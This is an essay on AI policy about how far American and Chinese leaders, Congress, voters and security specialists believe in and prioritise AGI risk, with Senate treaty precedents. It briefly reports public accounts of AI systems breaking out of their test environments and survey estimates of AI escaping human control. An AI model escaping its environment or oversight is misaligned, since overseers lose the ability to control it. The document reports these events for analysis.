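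Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) provides the strongest evidence on the other side. The magazine had rated every member of Congress on AI policy from 1 (skeptic) to 5 (booster). Of the 15 House Republicans who lost their seats, 13 were boosters, as were two of the five Republican senators who lost. In South Carolina, the winning Democrat ran ads accusing the incumbent of caring more about a data center than about the cost of living.

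But we can't tell much from 13 out of 15 without knowing how many boosters kept their seats. On Newsweek's data center scale, Republicans in Congress average 3.64 and Democrats 1.97, so any election that goes badly for Republicans will remove a lot of boosters. Gage reports that all eleven politicians targeted by two anti-industry campaign groups lost. That result has the same problem, because such groups tend to choose opponents who look beatable and this was a bad year for Republicans. The South Carolina ads were about living costs at least as much as about AI.

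Voters went against the industry in 40 of 41 local measures on data centers, across ten states, by Gage's count. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that large majorities of voters opposed building them in their own community. Hashim's reading fits all of this best. Data centers moved votes where people could vote on them directly, but there is no good sign that fear of superintelligence moved many votes anywhere.

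That is still useful to a leader who wants a deal. In Putnam's account, the Bonn summit depended on people at home who already wanted what foreigners were asking for. Opponents of data centers could play this part, because a cap on training would reduce demand for the buildings they dislike. But their support is limited because they can get what they want from a county ballot without China's help, and such restrictions slow only one of the two countries. Hashim cites a Goldman Sachs warning that short-term moratoria could affect about 45% of planned growth in American data center capacity, which would alarm anyone who thinks an American lead is necessary for safety.

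The elections may have changed the political risk of supporting a treaty more than the weight that legislators give to AI. Campaign groups on the industry's side spent $27.9 million and groups on the safety and populist side spent $44.4 million, according to Gage. Hashim notes that the main industry network lost the only competitive race it entered, and expects members of Congress to fear it less. In the senator's arithmetic above, this lowers c, the political risk of voting yes, and leaves s unchanged. If c fell from 2 to 1, the 67th senator would vote yes at a believed chance of disaster of about 12%, down from about 24%. Nobody has measured the real effect, but an election can quickly change how much legislators fear a well-funded opponent.

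A treaty would still need Republican votes. Hashim, writing the morning after the election, thought Democrats might end up with 56 Senate seats. They would then need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that end debate on an ordinary bill, and eleven to approve a treaty if every senator voted.

### Members of Congress

In early 2026, one person spent a few hundred dollars using language models to assess the position of every member of Congress on AI. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched the web for each member's public statements. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, then scored the statements on how seriously the member took AGI, how much they worried about a threat to humanity, and how far competition with China drove their position. The search found no substantial statements on AI from 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress. About 20 members seemed to take AGI seriously.

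For about a third of the 21 people on that list, six Republicans and one Democrat, the main concern was losing a race with China. Representative Bruce Westerman, an Arkansas Republican, suggested that humanity might have been better off never discovering the technology, but that it was now a race. His statement reflects belief, worry and high priority, yet it points away from an agreement. Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat who has been studying for a master's degree in machine learning, made nearly the opposite case, saying that even a one-in-a-thousand chance of human extinction was too much to ignore. In terms of the senator's arithmetic, Westerman gives the issue weight but thinks the downside of stopping is too great, while Beyer would act on a very low probability.

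Only seven of the 21 were senators, and only five of those showed any concern about safety. A treaty needs 67.

Across Congress, how seriously members took AGI had no obvious connection to their party or ideology. But most of those who worried most about a threat to humanity were Democrats, and the most conservative members were more likely to think about AI only in terms of China.

The exercise has serious weaknesses. A language model did the scoring, without a panel of human coders for comparison, and the scores vary with the wording of the instructions. The exercise's creator checked many quotations and some scores, found at least one minor mistake, and called the numbers noisy. Some of the evidence is also thin. One member is on the list because of a 2023 podcast appearance, and another because of a statement that AI would be among the most consequential technologies of the century, a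 view shared by many people who don't expect AGI. The count of 20 may therefore be too high.

The count may also be too low, because a senator can worry about superintelligence and see no advantage in talking about it. Public statements reflect a combination of belief, priority and political calculation. Newsweek's scorecard has a similar limitation. It covers votes and statements on safety, jobs, regulation, national security and data centers, and a member can be skeptical of data centers while thinking AGI is a fantasy. It does show that the parties' average views in Congress were close on safety and every other topic except data centers. Among voters, the parties have moved apart.

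A later count comes from *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a mid-2026 post by the head of CeSIA, a think tank that tries to persuade policymakers to take catastrophic risk seriously. According to the post, 40 current members of Congress (7%) have publicly discussed AGI or loss of control, up from a handful in early 2023, and the number doubles about every five and a half months. That rate cannot have held for the whole period, because five members in early 2023 would have become more than 800 by mid-2026, more than Congress has. The rate may describe the most recent growth, but it is not a sound basis for projecting future growth.

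The post sorts policymakers into four levels. At Level 0 they know that serious people think there is a big problem, and at Level 1 they are convinced that AI threatens human survival. At Level 2 they actively push for safety, and at Level 3 they do so even when they have to give something up or are left isolated. Roughly, Levels 0 and 1 reflect belief and worry, and safety becomes a priority at Level 2. The post places the 40 members' public discussions at Level 0 or 1, and counts about three members at Level 3.

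According to the post, lack of belief is the main bottleneck. It estimates that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had one serious conversation about catastrophic risk, and it blames the safety movement for doing too much research and too little persuading. The post acknowledges that its author has an interest in this conclusion. One sensible mechanism is that politicians do not prioritize problems they expect to arrive after they leave office. If that is right, persuading a senator that AGI is five years away and not thirty might also lead them to give it higher priority.

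The polling is evidence against this theory, at least for voters, a quarter of whom already believe in the danger but hardly act on it. Legislators may be different, because acting on such things is their job and they have staff to do it. But moving people from Level 1 to Level 2 looks like a separate task from getting them to Level 1. The post partly accounts for this by treating public pressure, which makes inaction politically damaging, as a second process that runs mostly independently of elite belief.

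Persuasion is also slow. The post cites research by David Broockman and Joshua Kalla in which ten-minute doorstep conversations shifted people's attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations. That is a very small change from one of the better methods known, and a busy minister is probably no easier to persuade than a voter at home. The post concludes that policymakers need to hear the same message many times from independent people.

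### Security officials

American national security specialists believe most strongly that transformative AI is near. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, surveyed 111 of them between 30 April and 15 July 2026 (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026, *AI and the Future of National Security*). Of these, 87% had served or were serving in the US government, and the median respondent had ten years of government experience. Respondents came from the Defense and State Departments, the White House, the intelligence agencies, Congress and elsewhere.

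Of these respondents, 63% expected AGI-like systems by 2032 and 80% by 2035, with superintelligence about five years after that. Most therefore expected AGI within the term of a senator elected in November 2026, which ends in January 2033. If they are right, that senator could not dismiss AGI as a problem for a successor.

The respondents also estimated the chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years. The median answer was 33%, and 87% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more, but the middle half of the answers ranged from 15% to 75%. Only one in four put the chance of an AI-caused global catastrophe by 2050 at 10% or more. Most of them therefore seem to think that AI could escape human control without causing a catastrophe, even over a longer period, so the 33% is not a forecast of disaster.

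Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also asked respondents how much risk of catastrophe they would accept. Of those who answered both questions, 61% put the actual risk at or above their own limit. The 61% can include people with low estimates, such as someone who thinks the risk is 1% but would tolerate only 0.5%. Even so, people who think a risk is already too high have a reason to want an agreement, and the respondents preferred caution to speed.

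The respondents' priorities show why this might not lead to an international agreement. Asked for the top threats from advanced AI, 72% included misuse by adversaries, 51% automated disinformation, and 39% the gradual surrender of human decisions to AI systems. Respondents worried that an adversary's AI could erode American technological superiority, and 54% thought AI would raise the risk of escalation between the United States and China. An official who most fears a Chinese AI might support limits on both sides, but might equally conclude that the United States must stay ahead. The ranking compares AI threats only with each other, so it does not show how respondents rank AI against a war over Taiwan or a terrorist attack.

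These numbers are less reliable as a picture of officials in general because the survey was supported by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, and more than 93% of respondents had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. People who choose to work on AI are more likely to think that it matters. The foreword defends the sample by its size, but a larger sample from the same pool reduces only chance error, not this selection bias. The survey is good evidence that the specialists who would brief a president expect AGI soon, but weak evidence about what generals and ambassadors who work on other issues think.

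The survey closed before most of the public reports of AI systems breaking out of their test environments, which came in late July and August, so the answers may understate how worried the same people were by the autumn.

In the foreword, the retired general Jack Shanahan and the institute's chief executive, Philip Reiner, draw a conclusion that fits the voters' poll. They write that these specialists had already reached the right verdict, but that this was not enough to produce progress in the institutions that need to act. The respondents themselves said that no institution had a mechanism to act on a warning that AI was slipping out of control. If Shanahan and Reiner are right, the problem in Washington's security agencies is now priority and organization rather than disbelief, and more briefings about timelines would do little to fix it.

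### Diplomats

There is no good survey of diplomats. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues looked for respondents with experience in diplomacy, among other fields, and some had worked at the State Department. But nearly all had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, which is probably not true of a typical ambassador.

The *political will* post reports that at least a third of the policymakers its author met at international forums had not reached even Level 0, meaning they did not know that serious people saw a large problem. This is a rough personal estimate from someone whose job is to tell policymakers about the problem, and who may well meet more of those who have not heard of it. It cannot support a percentage for diplomats as a whole, but it can show that some people at these forums had not heard the argument by mid-2026, more than three years after ChatGPT's release.

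The same think tank searched the 1,534 written submissions to the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI governance. "Cyber" appeared in 518 of them, or about a third. Only 32 discussed biological risk, 15 mentioned "superintelligence", 15 mentioned "artificial general intelligence", and one mentioned "takeover". The submissions go to diplomats in the process, so they are a fair guide to what organizations think is worth telling diplomats. They are a poor guide to what diplomats believe, and they don't reliably show what the organizations believe either. The think tank's post describes a joint submission to another international consultation from about ten groups, most of which had publicly called for red lines on AI. The groups named no specific risk because they feared that an official who disagreed about one would stop reading, so a keyword search would miss their concern.

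The documents that governments sign are better evidence of their priorities. At the most recent G7 meeting, according to the post, the main AI risk on the agenda was child safety. The ministers' declaration included cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons for the first time, but left out loss of control. This is limited evidence, because it comes from a single meeting of seven governments and a declaration records only what all of them could agree on. Still, the declaration was an obvious place for a government that gave loss of control high priority to mention it.

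Industry has had better access to officials than anyone who might raise the subject of transformative AI. The post cites Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, which counted 97 meetings on AI held by senior European Commission officials in 2023. Industry attended 84, civil society groups 12, and academics one. Culpepper's account of business power would lead one to expect this on a subject that few voters follow. However, the figures are three years old and concern European lawmaking at a time when companies had a large law to lobby over.

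The table gives the best available figure for each group and its date. The figures come from different questions, so the rows are not a ranking.

| Group | Date | Belief | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| American registered voters | May–June 2026 | 27% think extinction from AI likely (The Argument) | 6% put AI in their top two issues (The Argument) |
| American adults | September 2026 | 73% are concerned that AI could threaten human survival (Quinnipiac University Poll) | No comparable figure |
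| Midterm voters | November 2026 | No comparable figure | 56% call AI and data centers together a crucial or major factor (NBC exit poll, in Gage) |
| Members of Congress | Mid-2026 | 40 have publicly discussed AGI or loss of control | About three push for safety at a cost to themselves |
| American security specialists, nearly all with AI policy experience | April–July 2026 | 63% expect AGI-like systems by 2032 (Tkeshelashvili and colleagues) | 72% put misuse by adversaries among the top three AI threats; 39% put loss of human agency there |
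| Diplomats | Mid-2026 | At least a third of the policymakers whom one advocate met had not heard the case | G7 ministers named cyber and weapons risks and left out loss of control |

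## How do American and Chinese leaders' beliefs about advanced AI differ?

An American president who does not want a treaty will not send one to the Senate, and in China a few Party leaders decide whether to conclude one. Their beliefs may therefore matter more than public opinion, but they are harder to find out. Leaders have reasons to say different things about AI to voters, investors and each other. Better evidence comes from actions that require them to give something up, and from remarks that are awkward for their own position.

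### What Donald Trump has said

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk soon echoed him. Trump replied two days later in six social media posts, described in RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster': Trump rejects AI danger warnings* (2026). He called himself the "Hoax Buster", likened fear of an AI takeover to "the Global Warming Scam", and wrote that the only guardrail anyone needed was a strong and smart president. He added that the United States could not afford to lose an AI race with China.

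He took the same position with other governments. At the United Nations on 22 September, he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Two days later, hours before meeting Xi Jinping, he posted that he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is" and that China agreed (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*).

On 19 November Trump spoke to Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) quotes him calling AI "almost completely good", with some bad elements that need careful management. He then said the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation" and would not allow it. Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) has "globalist" instead of "robust". The difference matters because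 opposition to robust regulation would also cover American law, while opposition to globalist regulation might leave room for a deal between two governments. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has taken a position close to the second. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that he supports talks with China as long as they do not "drift toward global governance".

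Trump does consider the technology important. In the same Shenzhen speech he called AI the biggest technological transformation since the Industrial Revolution, Anadolu Ajansı reports, which is close to what researchers mean by transformative AI. But he denies that it will escape control and destroy people. He gives AI high priority while publicly admitting to little worry, and his aim appears to be winning. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) summarizes Trump's view as being that beating China is the main thing that matters. None of these remarks includes a date for AGI, so they do not show whether he thinks it is near.

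His administration's actions are more consistent with a race than with a hoax. Days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department began requiring data center operators in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil to get a license before giving Chinese customers access to advanced American chips. The rule could cost American chipmakers business, so it shows more convincingly than a slogan would that Washington wants to stay ahead. But Business Standard also describes pressure from Congress after a spying scandal at Nvidia, which may have influenced the rule as much as anyone's beliefs about AI did.

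### "Super intelligence" as a new name for AI

Trump now says "super intelligence", or SI, where most people say AI, and listeners can easily mistake this for a forecast. In an executive order of 29 September, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), he told federal agencies to adopt the new term. The change covers official communications, websites, reports and policy documents but not the wording of existing laws, according to Free Press Journal's *'Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence'* (2026). Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, 2026). Some agencies were still writing "AI" in early December.

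Trump's term is much broader than the specialists' "superintelligence", covering ordinary chatbots and a White House competition in which children explore the technology. He explained his choice on 4 December by saying, "It's not artificial, it's super" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). He added that it might sometimes be "too super" and that people had to be a little careful. The word probably reflects that AI impresses him, but it doesn't show that he expects machines to outthink people in every field.

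The White House announced in September that Xi had also accepted the term "super intelligence", but the two governments' own texts suggest otherwise. The American text refers to a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and "SI incidents", while the Chinese State Council's refers to an "AI Dialogue" and "AI incidents" (both quoted in ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). China's Foreign Ministry used "super intelligence" in its account of the November meeting, but only when reporting what Trump had said, so Beijing seems to treat it as his word.

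The administration's use of "superintelligence" to mean AI in general would cause confusion in a treaty. Under the MIRI draft, no party may build superintelligence, and a reader who used the administration's vocabulary would take this as a ban on all AI. A senator who opposed the treaty could exploit that reading. Negotiators would have to define what is banned by its abilities or by the computation used to train it. Before September 2026, an American official who mentioned superintelligence had probably thought about it, but the new usage makes that inference unsafe.

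### Bessent's more cautious line

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has done more than Trump to bring AI risk into talks with China. According to a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai, the Wall Street Journal reported in May that he would lead the American side of an official dialogue. In September he met Vice Premier He Lifeng and proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents that bear on national security. At the summit that week, the two countries agreed to set up a channel for these notifications and to hold regular talks.

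Roytburg calls Bessent's proposal for a channel with Beijing an early sign that the administration's public posture and private diplomacy do not fully match. Perhaps officials around the president worry more than he admits. That would fit the survey of security specialists, most of whom expect AGI-like systems by 2032. However, a government with no opinion about AGI would also want such a channel, because today's AI agents could attack a Chinese network without orders and Beijing might blame Washington. The proposal is therefore good evidence that Bessent takes present incidents seriously, but weak evidence about what he expects in 2032.

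The Russian outlet Sputnik reported that on 24 September, ten days after the hoax posts, Trump told Xi that AI concerned the future of humanity and that the two countries should keep talking about it. Sputnik gave no source, and if Trump did say this, he said it to someone he wanted to please. The report suggests that his public posts may not be his whole position, but we can't tell from it which version he believes.

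### What Xi Jinping has said

Xi often says that AI must stay under human control. He said so next to Trump at the White House in September and again in Shenzhen, where he asked for coordination against AI security risks. In July he called for shared rules and technical standards at a conference in Shanghai, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). A Chinese speech published by Fudan University quotes him asking officials to attach great importance to AI's "intrinsic and derivative risks", roughly the risks from the technology itself and from its wider effects.

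When a Chinese leader repeats a phrase this often, it is settled policy language. Officials are committed to it, but the repetition is weak evidence of how worried he is. Foreign diplomats at the UN Security Council had used nearly the same words the day before Xi said them in Washington.

"Human control" can also refer to different fears, such as an AI system that stops obeying people or a machine that decides to launch a weapon. In a one-party state, the phrase may also mean that the authorities should decide what AI tells citizens. *Seizing the window for China-U.S. AI cooperation* (Xiao, 2026), a commentary in a Chinese state magazine, lists autonomous weapons and nuclear decision-making among the rising dangers. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote in September that foreign powers could use AI to threaten social order, and named American models with advanced hacking abilities.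 He called AI the main battleground of global technological competition. Chen's fear is of rivals who have AI, which is closer to Trump's view of AI as a race than to Amodei's warning.

The Party's internal meetings are a better guide to Xi's priorities than his speeches abroad. The Politburo, the Party's two dozen or so top leaders, holds regular study sessions at which experts lecture and Xi then sets out policy. It devoted one to AI in October 2018 and another in April 2025. According to the official summary of the second, Xi admitted that China had gaps in basic theory and key technologies, called for self-reliance, and told officials to put applications first. Most of the summary concerned development, but Xi also spoke of unprecedented risks and asked for systems to monitor the technology, warn of danger and respond to emergencies.

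In August 2025 the State Council published its "AI Plus" plan, which aims to spread AI through science, industry, consumption, public services and government. The plan sets adoption targets for the newest smart devices and AI agents of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. By 2035 China is to enter a new stage of "intelligent economy and intelligent society", a goal repeated in the speech published by Fudan University. These targets all concern how widely people use AI, and none sets a level of ability that Chinese models must reach.

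Xi took the same approach in Shenzhen. On the day he asked Trump for safety coordination, he urged the other APEC economies to upgrade their industries with AI and called AI and the digital economy engines of growth (IANS, *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks*, 2026). Trump and Xi are closer on AI than the headlines suggest, because both want much more of it, though Xi is more willing to mention the risks in a speech that promotes it.

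### Does Beijing want AGI, or AI in every factory?

Specialists disagree about whether China's leaders are trying to build AGI. Those who doubt it point to the AI Plus initiative and to Xi's instruction to put applications first. They think Beijing sees AI as a technology like electricity or the internet, which makes factories, hospitals and ministries work better, and expects the country that uses it most widely to gain the most. American chip controls strengthen their case, since a country short of the best chips has good reason to compete by using AI widely instead of by training the largest models.

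There is also evidence that China is pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI). In April 2023 the Politburo called for attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng*, usually translated as "artificial general intelligence". The founder of DeepSeek and the chief executive of Alibaba have both named AGI as a goal. William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argue that Chinese institutions are pursuing it by routes that Americans overlook, such as AI that learns through a body in the physical world. On this view, the lack of a giant state-run training project is weak evidence that China isn't pursuing AGI, because observers are looking for a copy of the American approach.

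The 2023 phrase is limited evidence that Chinese leaders are seeking AGI, because Chinese writers also use it for general-purpose AI, which includes any large language model, and the meeting came five months after ChatGPT appeared. The companies do want to build AGI, but their chief executives' goals do not commit the Party, just as Altman's do not commit the US government. Still, AI Plus is poor evidence that Beijing has rejected AGI. A government can promote the use of current AI while funding research on more advanced systems, and both need chips, power and engineers.

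If Chinese leaders thought AGI was a few years away and would decide who dominates, they would probably gather their scarce best chips into a few very large training projects, even if factories and provinces had to wait. Their published plans describe no such effort. This makes an AGI push less likely but doesn't rule it out, because a secret project would not appear in published plans.

### Are Chinese leaders less convinced than American ones?

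Many Western analysts think American and Chinese leaders hold different beliefs about advanced AI. This is plausible, but the evidence usually compares different kinds of sources. The American evidence comes from AI executives and security specialists, who often talk about AGI, while the Chinese evidence comes from government plans, which hardly mention it. A fairer comparison would set American government documents beside Chinese ones, and American executives beside Chinese executives.

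Neither Trump nor Xi has publicly given a date for AGI, and executives in both countries say they want to build it, which narrows the gap between the two sides. America's AI Action Plan of 2025 discusses racing more than China's AI Plus initiative does, but it also sets no date for AGI. American and Chinese experts who met in October 2025 agreed that both countries see AI as a core source of future economic competitiveness, according to the text published by NCUSCR (2026), a nonprofit that promotes exchanges between the two countries. People who think AGI is impossible could agree with this, because it is a claim about economic competition.

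The survey of American security specialists has no Chinese counterpart, and Chinese officials may hold similar views but be unable to express them in public. The claim that Chinese leaders are less convinced therefore rests mainly on what they leave out of documents, and documents about industrial policy would leave out AGI whatever the leaders believed. I would not put much weight on that claim. The evidence better supports a narrower one, that Beijing's official plans give AGI less prominence than the American debate does.

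The common claim is also misleading if taken as a claim about danger. Xi has publicly discussed the risks more consistently than Trump, and only Trump has called fears of catastrophe a hoax.

### Which side would pay more for limits?

An example with invented numbers shows why belief and worry can pull in opposite directions. Suppose that AGI arrives soon with probability q. The country that gets it first gains 50, the other loses 50, and with probability d there is a disaster that costs each of them 100. A country expects to win with probability w. A cap on training prevents all of this, but costs the country 2 in inspections and lost business whether or not AGI was ever coming. The cap is then worth

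q × (50 + 100d − 100w) − 2

| Country | Chance AGI is near (q) | Chance of winning (w) | Chance of disaster (d) | Worth of the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behind, doubts AGI | 5% | 30% | 5% | −0.75 |
| Behind, expects AGI | 50% | 30% | 5% | +10.5 |
| Ahead, doubts AGI | 5% | 70% | 5% | −2.75 |
| Ahead, expects AGI | 50% | 70% | 5% | −9.5 |
| Ahead, expects AGI and fears it | 50% | 70% | 25% | +0.5 |

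The country that is behind and expects AGI would concede the most to get limits. The leading country resists a cap more strongly once it believes in AGI, unless it also comes to fear it. Trump publicly takes roughly the position of a leader who believes in AGI without fearing it, treating AI as an enormous prize and the danger as a hoax. Briefings that convinced him AGI was three years away, but not that it was dangerous, might make a deal less likely.

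The same briefing would have the opposite effect on Chinese leaders if they think they are behind. If they are less convinced about AGI, they have less reason to want limits now than they would later. But Chinese leaders who thought they were ahead would reason as the Americans do. In July, Asia Times (2026) described state media and commentators who claimed that Beijing was gaining the upper hand.

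### Why a state that doubts AGI might still sign

A government that doubts AGI sees almost no benefit in preventing it, but it may want something else in the package. In the example, the doubtful country that is behind would sign for any concession worth more than 0.75. For Xi, looser American chip controls are an obvious candidate, since they were among his top requests at the September summit. Beijing also gains standing by appearing to be the responsible power. In July it launched a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy, and pitched it to the developing world.

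The terms of the MIRI draft could also make signing easier, because people could keep using existing models and much of AI Plus could go ahead. A government that mainly wants AI for its factories would give up less than one that wants to advance the frontier. But it would still have to accept foreign inspectors and monitored data centers, which could be a lot to accept to prevent something it does not expect.

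A government that promises not to build AGI because it thinks AGI is impossible may not stay in the agreement if it changes its mind, since it would then lose more by keeping the promise. In the table, the doubtful leader loses 2.75 by accepting a cap, but 9.5 once it expects AGI. The draft lets a country withdraw, and one would expect it to do so at that point.

### Why each side hears tactics

Trump called warnings about AI a "sick conspiracy" to help China. ChinaTechNews reports that Chinese leaders and state-backed media called Amodei's warnings fearmongering to help the United States. Beijing had some grounds for this charge, because Amodei had argued for actively preventing China from becoming the dominant AI power, though he had also argued for cooperating with it.

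Both governments also discuss AI safety while pursuing other goals, so it is hard to tell how much their statements reflect concern about risk. Washington proposes talks on AI risk while tightening chip controls. Beijing asks for chips as well as cooperation on safety, and its partner Pakistan warned at the Security Council against using safety as a reason to deny countries technology.

Suppose an American official thinks there is a 50% chance that Beijing sincerely wants to cooperate on AI. A sincere government would call for cooperation 90% of the time, and an insincere one that wants to slow its rival would do so 80% of the time. When Xi calls for cooperation, the official's estimate should rise only to about 53%. If Beijing instead made a real concession, such as admitting inspectors to a data center, which a sincere government would do 50% of the time and an insincere one 5%, the estimate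 should rise to about 91%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why years of speeches about human control have changed few minds in Washington. Chinese officials can learn even less from Trump's speeches, since he denies the danger that his Treasury secretary wants to discuss.

*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes limited talks in which officials and technical experts would exchange good practice on cyber threats, weapons-related misuse and unreliable systems. The talks would exclude export controls and would not aim to negotiate a deal. Both governments could find them useful without sharing a view of AGI or having much trust in each other's motives. But the talks would not address the size of training runs, where an agreement would require greater concessions.

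## Have legislatures refused treaties because the threat seemed distant?

If low salience blocks agreements that require sacrifices, we would expect legislatures to have a record of rejecting treaties against dangers that seemed distant. Four treaties that went to the US Senate are a fair test, because each had a president's support. The Senate voted down the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, took almost fifty years to approve the Geneva Protocol on gas and germ warfare, and has never voted on the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. It approved the Chemical Weapons Convention, although few voters were paying attention.

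A senator can oppose a treaty for reasons unrelated to how near the danger is. A senator who thinks the danger is remote assigns a lower probability to disaster (p) or gives it less weight (s), while one who expects other countries to cheat thinks the treaty will remove a smaller share of the risk (r). Party loyalty, worries about sovereignty and pressure from lobbyists add to the drawbacks of voting yes (c).

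### The nuclear test ban

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans all nuclear explosions and provides for a worldwide network of monitoring stations and short-notice inspections. President Clinton sent it to the Senate in September 1997. Jesse Helms, the Republican who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, refused to consider it until Clinton also submitted two unrelated agreements, one of them the Kyoto climate protocol. Two years passed without a hearing on the test ban.

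The danger did not look distant in 1999, because India and Pakistan had tested nuclear weapons the year before and were fighting in Kashmir. Arlen Specter, a Republican senator who voted for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, called ratification "basically a matter of survival", in a statement collected by International Information Programs, a US government information service.

The United States had not tested a nuclear weapon since 1992, so the treaty would not have stopped anything it was doing. Even the senators who voted no wanted the testing moratorium to continue, according to International Information Programs' *Congressional Report* (1999). They objected to making it permanent, arguing that confidence in old warheads would fade without tests and that other countries could hide small explosions. Some thought a more dangerous world might require new weapons, which would need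 testing. These senators saw a nearer threat as a reason to vote no, much as Representative Westerman's worry about AI leads him toward a race rather than an agreement.

The procedure also favored the opponents. Senator Jon Kyl of Arizona had spent months quietly collecting pledges, and by the end of September 42 of the 55 Republicans had promised to vote no, eight more than he needed. The majority leader, Trent Lott, then offered Democrats the vote they had been demanding all summer, with 14 hours of debate and less than two weeks' notice. The Democrats accepted without knowing about the pledges. Within days, senators of both parties saw that the treaty would fail, and 62 of them signed a letter asking for a delay. But the Senate had fixed the date by unanimous consent, so any one senator could refuse to move it, and several did. On 13 October, 48 senators voted for the treaty, 51 voted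 against it, all of them Republicans, and one voted "present".

*How The US Senate Rejected CTBT Ratification* (Kimball, 1999) cites a June poll in which 82% of Americans, including 80% of Republicans, wanted the Senate to approve the treaty. Days after the vote, only 49% of the public knew it had happened, according to Pew Research Center's *Senate Test Ban Vote Little Noticed, Less Understood* (1999). Opponents had judged that support for the treaty was shallow and that the issue would soon fade. Vice President Al Gore, who was running for president, released a campaign advertisement about it the day after the vote, but the 2000 election was decided on other issues. Low salience therefore helped defeat the treaty, because senators could vote against the wishes of four in five Americans at little political risk, whether or not they thought the danger was remote.

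It is less clear that more attention would have saved the treaty. Among people who had heard something about the senators' reasons, 35% called the rejection a good thing and 49% a bad thing, compared with 21% and 45% among those who had heard nothing about them. Learning the arguments may therefore have helped the treaty's opponents slightly more than its supporters, as Putnam's account of politicized issues would suggest. But party may explain some of the difference, since 28% of Republicans had heard a lot about the vote, compared with 17% of Democrats.

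Kimball, who supported the treaty, also blames the White House. Clinton praised it in two State of the Union addresses but never appointed anyone to run a campaign for it, although he had done so for the expansion of NATO in 1998. His cabinet began serious lobbying only after the Senate had scheduled the vote, when Kyl already had the votes he needed.

### The Geneva Protocol

Poison gas was not a distant threat in 1925, since armies had used it in the First World War, which had ended less than seven years before. That year's Geneva Protocol banned the use of gas and bacteriological weapons in war. The United States had led the negotiations. President Coolidge, the Navy, the War Department and General John Pershing, who had commanded American forces in the war, all supported the protocol, according to EBSCO, a reference publisher.

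Advocates of chemical warfare campaigned against the protocol in speeches and the popular press. According to *U.S. Ratification Failure*, an online history, they argued that gas was humane and could shorten wars, that a ban would leave the country unprepared, and that no treaty could hold back a known weapon. The protocol stayed in the Foreign Relations Committee without a vote by the full Senate. *Geneva Protocol*, a reference page from the Federation of American Scientists, dates the Senate's consent to 16 December 1974, forty-nine and a half years after the signing. The United States completed ratification in 1975 and reserved the right to use chemical weapons against an enemy that used them first.

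An earlier vote makes it hard to attribute this delay to how distant the threat seemed. At a conference in Washington in 1922, the United States proposed a similar ban on gas as part of a treaty that also covered submarines, and the Senate approved that treaty without a dissenting vote, FAS reports. The danger cannot have come to seem much more remote in three years, but the politics had changed. The American delegation in 1922 included a senator, according to NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats. By 1926 the supporters of chemical warfare had also organized a campaign. The 1922 ban may have passed easily partly because few people had yet noticed it, in which case low attention helped it pass.

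### The Law of the Sea

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea sets rules for shipping, fishing and mining in the oceans. Unlike the other treaties discussed here, it does not protect against any particular catastrophe. Brookings' *Outlaw of the Sea* recounts that President Reagan refused to sign it in 1982, arguing that it would harm American national and business interests, especially in seabed mining.

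After other countries agreed to changes, Clinton sent the convention to the Senate in 1994. The Foreign Relations Committee held its first hearings nine years later, according to *Will the U.S. Senate Finally Give Its "Advice and Consent"*, a post on the legal blog dwkcommentaries. The committee approved the convention unanimously in 2004, but the session ended without a floor vote and the convention went back to the committee. In 2007 the committee approved it again, by 17 votes to 4 according to Global Issues' *U.S.: Republicans Sink Law of the Sea Ratification for Now* (2012), but the full Senate again did not vote. The Obama administration listed it as a priority, but it "became deprioritized" in 2010 and 2011 while the White House worked on health care, according to *Neo-Isolationists Scuttle UNCLOS* (2015).

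Supporters made a serious push in 2012, but 31 senators had signed a letter promising to vote no, and another came out against the convention. On 16 July, Rob Portman and Kelly Ayotte joined them, bringing the total to the 34 needed to block it. Brookings notes that both hoped to be the Republican candidate for vice president that year. Heritage Action (2012), a conservative campaign group, had led the lobbying against the convention. The news agency IPS reported that the senators were defying both the Navy and the US Chamber of Commerce, and that Senator James Inhofe called the outcome a victory for American sovereignty.

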